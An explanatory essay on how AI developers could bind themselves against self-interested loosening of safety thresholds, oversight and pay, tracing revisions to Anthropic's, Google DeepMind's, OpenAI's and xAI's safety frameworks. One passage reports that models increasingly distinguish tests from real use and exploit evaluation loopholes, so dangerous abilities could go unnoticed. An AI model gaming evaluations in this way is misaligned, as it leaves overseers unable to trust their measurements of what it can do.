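# How AI Developers Can Bind Themselves Against Self-Interested Changes to Safety Thresholds, Oversight and Pay

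## Why a company may loosen its own rules, and what a commitment device does

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety rules for themselves. A company typically names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and promises to add safeguards, hold a model back or stop training if one of its models turns out to have it. The company also tests its own models for that ability, and it can usually rewrite the rule. The standard remedy for promises of this kind is what economists call a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that whoever made the promise is more likely to keep it.

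Suppose a developer has finished a model that customers are waiting for. A rival launched something similar last month, and a funding round depends on the release. The final tests put the model over a safety threshold that the developer published eighteen months ago, and the safeguards promised for that level are not ready. The executives own shares whose value depends on the launch, and they can propose a new version of the policy, with a higher threshold, to a board they helped to choose. They may have a decent argument that the old threshold was a guess, the test is crude and the rival has already released its model, so the rule could be loosened without anyone lying.

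The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to make parts of it law. A *safety threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers often describe thresholds in words, which leaves room for argument about whether a model has reached one.

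Shareholders normally elect the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. A board is one kind of *oversight body*, meaning any board, trust, committee or foundation whose task is to check the managers. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. That form gives directors legal grounds for putting safety ahead of profit, but it does not commit them to any particular safety threshold.

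Insiders can benefit from changing three kinds of rule: safety thresholds, oversight and pay. Raising a threshold can allow the company to release a particular model that the old threshold would have blocked. Weakening oversight, by changing who sits on the board, what it can veto or what information it receives, doesn't release a model by itself, but it makes every later change easier, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. A bonus tied to revenue or launch dates gives its holder a reason to loosen the other rules, and executives with influence over their own pay can arrange such bonuses for themselves. Legislators also have a conflict of interest when they set their own pay, so the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after an election.

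### Why a good plan stops looking good

This problem is generally called *time inconsistency*, which means that the plan that is best today is no longer preferred when the time comes to act. It can arise even if nothing unexpected happens in between. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a person who plans how to spread his consumption over the coming years and remains free to reconsider. Even if all his forecasts come true, he generally will not follow the plan, because of how he discounts the future.

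A person may value a future pleasure according to its calendar date (champagne on a birthday) or its distance from now. Distance shrinks every day, so any weight based on it keeps changing. Strotz showed that for people to always stand by their plans when they reconsider them, each extra year of delay must cut this weight by the same proportion, so that something t years away has the weight k^t for some constant k. He doubted that many people are born discounting this way and thought they more often overvalue whatever is close.

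This example uses invented numbers to show the reversal. A developer's managers give full weight to what happens now, half weight to what happens in one year and two-fifths to what happens in two. Releasing a risky model next year would be worth 10 to them at that time, while holding it back would be worth 15 a year later. Today they value release at 5 and restraint at 6, so they write a rule that requires restraint. A year later, with the same tastes and no new information, they value release at 10 and restraint at 7.5, so they want a different rule.

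Strotz saw two sensible responses for someone who knows this about himself. He can plan only what he will actually carry out, or he can precommit, either by removing the later option or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their options open. Similarly, an AI company that cannot predict what its models will do in two years has a respectable reason not to bind itself.

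Some changes of preference involve no such conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, compared two hotel guests. One knows he will want to watch the late film and asks for a room with a television. The other knows he will want to watch it too, but asks for a room without a television so that he can't. A developer that expects to revise its thresholds as the science improves is like the first guest, while one that expects to want a higher threshold because of a launch date, and would like to stop itself from adopting it, is like the second.

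Even a company with patient, disciplined managers can have this problem, for reasons Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In their example of a flood plain, the best outcome is that nobody builds there. But once people have built, the best thing the government can do is pay for dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then pays. It makes the best choice available at every step and still ends up with a worse result, because people built in expectation of its later choice, and by the time it chooses, they have already built. Kydland and Prescott insisted that the policymakers in their argument need be neither stupid nor evil. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasized that the result appears even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting aims. The work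 was part of what earned Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004).

The flood plain problem has a close counterpart in AI development. Investors, customers and staff guess what a developer will do when a model crosses a safety threshold. If they expect it to release the model anyway, they sign contracts, build data centres and take jobs that depend on the release. Stopping would then hurt all of them, and even a conscientious board may conclude that release is the lesser evil. If these outsiders had believed the rule from the start, fewer would have come to depend on the release. So a developer's private resolve, however sincere, is not enough, and outsiders have to believe in the rule before they make these decisions.

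Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see a departure from them, and institutions that make changing the rules slow except in emergencies. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. Strotz had reached a similar view when writing about personal weakness. He would trust a person's judgement today about how much to save, provided the plan began a couple of years from now.

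### Binding oneself and binding others

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Political theorists have often seen a constitution as a people binding itself in the same way. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) traces the comparison to Spinoza, who wrote that kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. In a 1979 book, Elster had treated central banks and constitutional supermajorities as self-binding, but by 2000 he had largely changed his mind about politics. He now argued that the people who write a constitution are often trying to bind somebody else, such as a future majority they distrust.

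His doubt applies even more strongly to a company, which, unlike Ulysses, is many people with different aims. The founders who wrote the safety framework may have meant it, while the investors who arrived later never promised anything. Safety researchers may want a strict threshold partly to restrain the sales department. Employees with shares want both a safe product and a high valuation. People also leave, and Strotz illustrated this kind of turnover with a family in which the eldest brother controls the estate, and everyone knows that each year the eldest will die and the next will take over. The current head may lock the money in a trust, or he may favour the people he likes while he still can.

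*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rival states about powerful AI, describes the same difficulty. A promise that would be believable from a decision-maker with fixed aims can fail because the people in charge change, and because the same people may come to want different things as they get closer to gaining more power. A commitment device therefore has to bind both the current managers, when they are tempted to break their promise, and their successors, who never made it. Binding successors needs its own justification, since they may know more than the founders did.

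### Correction and self-interest

Safety rules do need changing, because a threshold written before anyone had seen the capability it describes will sometimes be set at the wrong level. An *honest correction* is a change that the decision-makers would make even if they gained nothing by it. A *self-interested change* is one that they would not make without the gain. Either kind of change may be right or wrong on the merits.

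In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks students of politics how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, they have unusually good grounds for trusting the earlier Ulysses, because he described the later request in advance and told them to refuse it. People who write safety frameworks can rarely give such specific instructions, and they cannot tell their successors to reject every future change, because they expect to learn things and want their successors to act on what they learn.

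The earlier self does not always deserve to win. Schelling thought most everyday cases were easy, since people side with the sober man over the drunk one. But he noticed that he was always awake when he wrote about getting up in the morning, so no one spoke for the self who would rather stay in bed. People who draft thresholds when no model is close to reaching them have a similar bias, because they do not feel what the company would lose by stopping and have not seen the model that would reach the threshold.

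From outside, a justified change to a safety rule and a self-interested one look alike. Managers tend to re-examine a threshold when a model approaches it, which is also when they stand to gain most from moving it. They hold most of the test results, and they may sincerely believe their own argument for the change, as people with an interest in the outcome often do. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, for instance, outsiders could read its reasons but could not observe what it would have done with no money at stake.

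The direction of a developer's revisions gives a partial clue to its motives. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a reason to revise safety frameworks, mostly by making them stricter. A developer that revises its rules in good faith as it learns should therefore tighten them some of the time. If every revision loosens the rules and comes just before a launch, it is reasonable to suspect self-interest, though the pattern doesn't prove it. Because motives are so hard to observe, the designer of a commitment device does better to change what people stand to gain.

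### Two ways out of a rule

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates a commitment device with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying. The seller can see this, and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

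Schelling then noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If the third party accepts and waives the forfeit, the buyer is no longer bound. Betting with many people would help, because the seller would have to persuade each of them. Negotiating through an agent would also help if the agent's instructions come from a board that cannot meet again for several months. Pledging one's reputation can work too, provided that both the promise and the outcome are public.

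An AI developer's managers have the same two exits. They can get the rule changed, or they can break it and take the consequences. The following model of that choice is an illustration constructed for AI developers, and none of the works above contains it. Its terms are:

- **G**, the gain: what the decision-makers themselves get from being free of the rule today. It includes money and standing, and also the satisfaction of seeing their company win if they believe the world needs it to.
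- **p**, the chance of approval: how likely it is that whoever must agree to an amendment will agree, counting repeat attempts.
- **s**, the share left after the delay: the fraction of G that remains by the time an approved amendment takes effect.
- **c**, the cost of seeking the change: the effort, concessions and public embarrassment of asking, whether or not the request succeeds.
- **q**, the chance of a penalty: how likely it is that someone detects a breach and punishes it.
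- **F**, the penalty: what the decision-makers personally lose if that happens.

Amending pays if p × s × G > c.

Breaking pays if G > q × F.

A device holds against self-interest only if neither inequality is true. If it prevents only breaking the rule or only changing it, people will do the other. A long delay shrinks s but doesn't stop a manager from ignoring the rule. A ruinous penalty doesn't help if the same manager can quickly get the rule repealed, or can get the penalty clause repealed and then break the rule. Quietly scoring a model just below the threshold counts as breaking the rule, with a low q because few outsiders can check the score.

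A captured board raises p and lowers q, so a small change in who appoints directors can weaken a commitment in both ways. Pay tied to launches raises G. The size of G also makes AI a hard case. A penalty has to exceed the gain as the most aggressive future decision-maker would see it, Patell and Guest point out, or that person can feign restraint and renege later. Patell and Guest add that sums now considered enormous may look trivial to whoever holds very powerful AI. They are writing about governments, but a fine fixed in today's dollars would have the same weakness against a company whose next model could multiply its revenue.

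The model assumes that one person makes the company's decisions by weighing averages, which is not true of any company. It also leaves out whether the rule is worth keeping. An honest correction needs the same approver's consent and is subject to the same delay as a self-interested change. Until the correction takes effect, the company must either obey a rule that it has good reason to think mistaken or break it.

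## How AI developers have changed their safety thresholds

AI developers have both changed their rules and broken them, and they have done each in several ways. A safety threshold works only as part of a chain: the policy describes a dangerous ability, a test looks for it, a safeguard has to follow, and someone must do all this on time. Loosening any one link can be enough to free the company. A commitment device therefore has to close six routes:

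- Rewriting the text: the company deletes the promise or turns it into an aim.
- Redefining the threshold: the promise stays, but a model has to be more capable before it applies.
- Replacing the test: the definition stays, but different evidence decides whether a model meets it.
- Narrowing the safeguard: the company must still respond to a dangerous model, but with less.
- Reinterpreting a vague term: the wording stays, and somebody decides what it means.
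- Missing a deadline: the company does what it promised, but late.

A developer can reinterpret a term in its policy or miss a deadline without amending the policy. So even a very strict amendment rule, which says who may change the policy and how, will not prevent either.

### Anthropic's policy up to version 2.2

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions of the company's safety framework, from September 2023 to July 2026. Together, these versions include examples of all six routes.

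Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 1.0 also fixed many details in advance, including how often to test and how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities.

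Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, kept the central promise but loosened many of the procedures supporting it. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The company also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This change could be seen as stricter, since a model can pass a fixed test simply because the test is poor, and having to make an argument puts the burden of proof on the company. But the company also chooses the evidence for its argument, and outsiders can no longer compare a test result with a standard set beforehand.

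Version 2.0 also redefined a threshold. Under version 1.0, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but under version 2.0 it triggered only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what to worry about, and no longer thought abilities at that level called for the stronger safeguards. Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, and began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards.

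In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of version 1.0 of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. Staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tests that the policy named. They ran some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, they did not design the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required between current models and the threshold.

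Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and a three-day delay probably did no harm. In three of the four cases, though, Anthropic broke, or arguably broke, a rule in version 1.0 and then relaxed it in version 2.0, which allowed a longer interval, a free choice of tests, and rough estimates in place of the fixed margin. The log records no penalty. Outsiders would probably never have learned of most of these lapses if Anthropic had not reported them, so any penalty for such lapses has to avoid punishing disclosure.

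Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) mostly tightened and clarified the policy. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI-research threshold in two, with a lower level for automating the work of entry-level researchers and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. But it removed Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic now committed only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

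Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in May 2025, the same month as Claude Opus 4, amended a footnote about protecting models from theft. This protection is one of the safeguards Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The earlier text had excused the company from defending against highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new text extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking help with biological weapons are more likely to get it by tricking a public model than by stealing one, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument may well be right, but the amendment still loosened the safeguard, though it changed no thresholds.

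### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two AI-research thresholds, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole safety policy with version 3.0, which did not include the lower threshold.

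Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separately lists, for each dangerous ability, what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that a developer who pauses alone may leave AI development to less careful ones.

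The two lists can differ widely, as their entries on automated research show. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. In its own list, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the results. It does not promise to keep such attackers out, or to stop if it fails to do so. Its commitment on simpler biological weapons is firmer: it promises to keep its safeguards at least as strong as they already are.

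Removing the unilateral pause is the clearest loosening in the changelog, but version 3.0 also tightened reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models in absolute terms and explains why their benefits justify that danger. Outside experts must review the report if it covers models over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

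Anthropic moved many of its deadlines into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals, not hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. This record makes missed or weakened goals easy to spot, although Anthropic itself decides whether it has met each goal.

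The four revisions that followed within five months tightened the policy in some respects and loosened it in others. Version 3.1 (April) clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 (also April) tightened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic, and the Trust elects a majority of the company's board.

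Version 3.3 (May) made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new text sets a higher bar for the model, which must stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon now needs only the potential for harm comparable to COVID-19. It is unclear from the wording alone whether a particular model would reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one.

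Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, added a stricter requirement that Anthropic disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also loosened two rules. Anthropic must now show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 also redefined the automated-research threshold, for the second time since February.

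### Redefining the automated-research threshold

This threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that each advance accelerates the next. In February, version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that overall progress doubles or only that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose overall progress and called the change a clarification. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, which also depends on other things, such as computing power, so a model is likely to reach the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose.

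The baseline also changed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the April wording, which compares the pace of progress with what it would have been without significant help from AI. Under the July wording, the pace must be double both that baseline and the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

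To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024. Its fastest sustained rise before AI began to help was 15 points a year, and without AI it would now be rising by only 8.

| Version | Baseline | Pace that reaches the threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | average pace of 2018–2024 | 20 points a year |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | pace expected today without AI's help | 16 points a year |
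| 3.4 (July 2026) | the higher of today's pace without AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped | 30 points a year |

A company progressing at 18 points a year would meet the April standard for pace but not the July one. With other numbers, the February standard could be the easiest to meet, but the July standard can never be easier than the April one, because it keeps the same comparison and adds another. The April and July standards also depend on whether automation plausibly explains the doubling. In April it was enough that the trend could lead to further acceleration, while in July further acceleration had to seem likely.

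Anthropic gave a substantive reason for the July change, arguing that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress is steady, there may be no reason to expect runaway progress. The new wording is a correction if the threshold is meant to mark the start of a runaway process, but a loosening if it is meant to warn how much the company already depends on AI to do its research.

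Outsiders soon disagreed about whether the threshold had already been crossed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied non-public data at Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The July redefinition had taken effect a week before that date. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold of dramatic acceleration looked as if it had already been crossed.

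Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. But including expected doublings leaves the company largely to judge when the threshold is met. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the official who proposes changes to it also decides how to interpret it.

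Here the company used its discretion against its own interests, under the stricter July definition, which counts against the view that it redefined the threshold to avoid ever reaching it. But the declaration restricted the company less than it would have under a policy with a unilateral pause. Crossing the threshold now makes outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports compulsory and triggers some conditional promises about rivals, but it does not by itself halt anything. Anthropic later announced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It was also considering another revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

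### Changes at Google, OpenAI and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0, published in September 2025, and finds that several passages became vaguer. The threshold for AI research had mentioned a doubling of progress compared with 2020–2024, but now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none. Version 2.0 stated that the company *would* update its safety arguments through further testing, while version 3.0 states that it *may* do so if it deems this necessary. The new version also allows the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it adds to what competitors already create. This comparison lists changes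 that lowered the framework's scores, so it doesn't settle whether the revision loosened the framework overall.

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list from the version it published in February 2025. A company can loosen a capability threshold by changing its test or definition, but a flat refusal leaves less room for this, so a company that no longer wants to be bound by it has little choice but to delete it publicly.

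OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Anterola and colleagues were still using that version in July 2026. An earlier version included a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk and add them to the framework. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable commitment in the current version. They also found that it lets OpenAI consider what competitors do when judging whether its own safeguards are adequate. OpenAI is one of the few developers to put numbers on a threshold. A model reaches the highest level for AI self-improvement when it makes a full generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

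The sequence of events at xAI looks worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The final text also replaced many uses of "would" with "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The draft was not binding, so xAI broke no rule by removing the thresholds. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI broke a promise to share evaluation results when it released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

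### What a changelog can show about motive

A good changelog records what changed, when, and what reason the company gave. Outsiders can then check whether a change followed a breach, as it did with version 2.0, or came shortly before a launch, and they can assess the stated reason. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log they could not easily tell whether Google DeepMind and xAI had adapted their policies or weakened them. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published extensive reasons for version 3.0 of its policy.

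A changelog cannot show whether a change was an honest correction or a self-interested one, and the company writes the entries itself. Anthropic described version 2.1 on its website as minor updates and did not mention the promise it had dropped, though the changelog inside the policy document does. The label "clarified" is especially uninformative, because choosing between two readings of a vague sentence can move a threshold a long way. A change to an interpretation or an internal test may never appear in the changelog.

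Anthropic has tightened its safety rules as well as loosened them, so it passes the simplest test of good faith. But most of the tightening added reports, reviewers and new categories of danger, while most of the loosening reduced what the company must do, or stop doing, once it finds a danger. Self-interest would produce this pattern, since reports cost much less than a halted launch. Honest learning could also produce it, because a company can confidently promise a report long before it knows which safeguards will work.

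The log would be more informative if a company that redefined a threshold also had to publish how its existing models, and those in training, score under both the old and the new definition. Readers could then see whether the change moved a nearly finished model from above the threshold to below it, whatever reason the company gave.

### Comparing thresholds across companies

A common standard would make it easier to judge one developer's changes. Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI tried to provide one by scoring twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked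 the scores for consistency.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from developers omitting practices that a competitor has already written down.

Most of the frameworks lacked a clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards prove insufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on this criterion, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Even xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Anthropic's score was for version 2.2, which still contained the unilateral pause. An earlier count by METR, which Anterola and colleagues cite, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve policies. The two findings are consistent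 if many developers mention a halt without binding themselves to one.

These scores measure what a framework says, so a careful developer with a thin document scores badly and one that ignores its detailed document scores well. A framework can also earn credit for having a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Anterola and colleagues found that an auditor often could not compare different companies' thresholds. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result, so a model could cross one threshold but not the other. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy described the danger but left the threshold for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category.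 Companies also often rely on private tests, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed even one company's threshold. Each developer can then claim to meet commitments like those of its rivals while doing less, which puts pressure on the others to do less too.

They proposed translating the cyber thresholds into expected harm, which for each type of attack is

expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack.

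The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack. Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative estimates for the numbers. They concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible figure for biological weapons, because there have been too few sophisticated modern attacks to base an estimate on.

A common threshold was easier to find for automated research. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal pace of progress for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company makes fifteen months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggested a common minimum of five times the normal pace for at least three months. Every company should be able to accept this minimum because it takes a more advanced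 model to trigger it.

Anterola and colleagues applied their proposed formula to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's capability index had risen from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 points a year between two earlier models. That is 2.7 times the earlier pace, which is well below the proposed minimum of five but above the factor of two in Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic's threshold, however, covers a full year of progress and depends on whether automation caused it. The same measurements can therefore look alarming or reassuring depending on the multiple, the period and the baseline, all of which companies now choose for themselves. Anterola and colleagues add that companies could still get around a common formula. Because the calculation uses release dates, a company could delay a release to make its progress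 look slower, and an auditor might need to see the models before the public does.

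## Delaying the date on which a change takes effect

People who loosen a rule benefit most if the change applies to a decision they already face. *Deferred effect* means that an adopted change applies only after a set time or event. If the company publishes the change at the start of the wait, the wait is also a *notice period*.

Delay can discourage a self-interested change in three ways, each requiring a different length of delay. First, if the delay outlasts the pending decision, the change comes too late to help with it, which reduces s, the share of the gain left after the delay. Second, a delay of a few weeks gives staff, journalists, customers and regulators time to read the change and object, which makes approval less likely and the change riskier to propose. Third, if the delay lasts until other people hold the relevant posts, which may take years, the benefit goes to someone not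 yet chosen.

### Congressional pay and the veil of ignorance

Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of senators and representatives takes effect only after the next election of representatives. Those elections come every two years, so the wait can last from a few weeks to about two years. James Madison proposed the amendment in 1789, but the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992. In 1873, Congress raised its members' salaries by half and backdated the rise two years, so even members who had just lost their seats collected it. After a public outcry, Congress repealed the rise the following year.

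In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule classes the amendment as a *veil of ignorance rule*, one that curbs self-interest by making decision-makers unsure who will gain. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Under the amendment, a representative who votes for a pay rise may be as greedy as ever, but cannot be certain of still being in office to receive it. Vermeule also described drawbacks of such rules. People who cannot see how a decision will affect them may have less information about it, and less reason to make a decision at all.

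Most members of Congress can expect to receive any pay rise they vote for, even though it cannot take effect until after the next House election. In most election years, more than nine in ten representatives who run again win, and about two-thirds of senators are not up for election. The election restrains members mainly by giving angry voters a chance to remove them before the rise takes effect.

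The amendment also applies only to new laws. An act of 1989 gives members an automatic annual rise that follows private-sector wages. John Boehner, then a member of the House, argued in court that each rise needed its own intervening election. In *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. It held that the 1989 act was the law that varied members' pay, that an election had taken place before the first adjustment in January 1991, and that later adjustments only carried out the act. Congress has since repeatedly voted to cancel the automatic rise, and salaries stayed at $174,000 from 2009 until at least 2025. Fear of voters, rather than the amendment, seems to have held pay down.

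A safety threshold could loosen without a notice period in the same way if it were set by a formula. Suppose a policy allowed a model to be as dangerous as the most dangerous model a rival had released. The threshold would rise whenever a rival released a more dangerous model, and the company would never have to announce an amendment. A designer can prevent this by requiring a new notice period each time the formula loosens the threshold.

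Companies also have no general election, and executives who own shares keep benefiting from a looser threshold after they leave. Delaying a change so that only unknown successors gain from it therefore works less well for thresholds than for salaries. But a company can still keep its decision-makers from knowing which models a change will favour by applying a higher threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun. The people approving the change then won't know how those models will score or whether the company will be ahead of its rivals.

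### Why executives must wait before they trade

US securities regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Executives may sell shares in their own company, but not using important information that the public lacks. Since 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1 has offered a defence to executives who write a plan for future sales while they have no such information. The planned sales remain lawful even if the executives learn such information before the sales happen. The original rule set no minimum time between adopting the plan and making the first sale.

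Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, looked for signs that executives were abusing their plans to sell shares. They collected more than 20,000 plans from regulatory filings made between January 2016 and May 2020, grouped the sales by the time between plan and sale, and compared the later share price with that of the company's industry. About 14% of plans led to a sale within 30 days and 39% within 60. The quickest sales tended to come before a fall in the share price relative to the industry, as though the sellers had expected bad news, and the pattern faded as the wait grew longer.

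The executives in this study chose how long to wait, so we cannot infer from it how they would have behaved under a compulsory delay. Some might simply have planned further ahead.

In December 2022 the Commission introduced a compulsory wait before directors and officers can trade under a new plan. The wait lasts 90 days, or until two business days after the company publishes its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to 120 days. Most others wait 30 days, and the company does not have to wait. Changing the amount, price or timing of the planned sales restarts the wait. The rule also bars most overlapping plans, because an executive with several could cancel the ones that turned out badly.

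The length of this wait depends on how long the inside knowledge stays secret. The executive loses much of the advantage once the quarterly results are published. Managers of an AI company have a similar advantage because they know how the next model is doing on its tests. A notice period modelled on the trading rule would last a minimum number of days, and longer if the company had not yet released or abandoned that model.

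### How much notice Anthropic must give

In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to record any update in the document before implementing it. Version 2.1 had much the same rule, requiring an update to the public text "before any changes take effect". Neither version set a minimum notice period, so an hour would have been enough. Version 3.0 relaxed the rule to allow publication "prior to or on its effective date", and version 3.4 (2026) keeps that wording, so Anthropic can now publish a change on the day it takes effect, with no advance notice.

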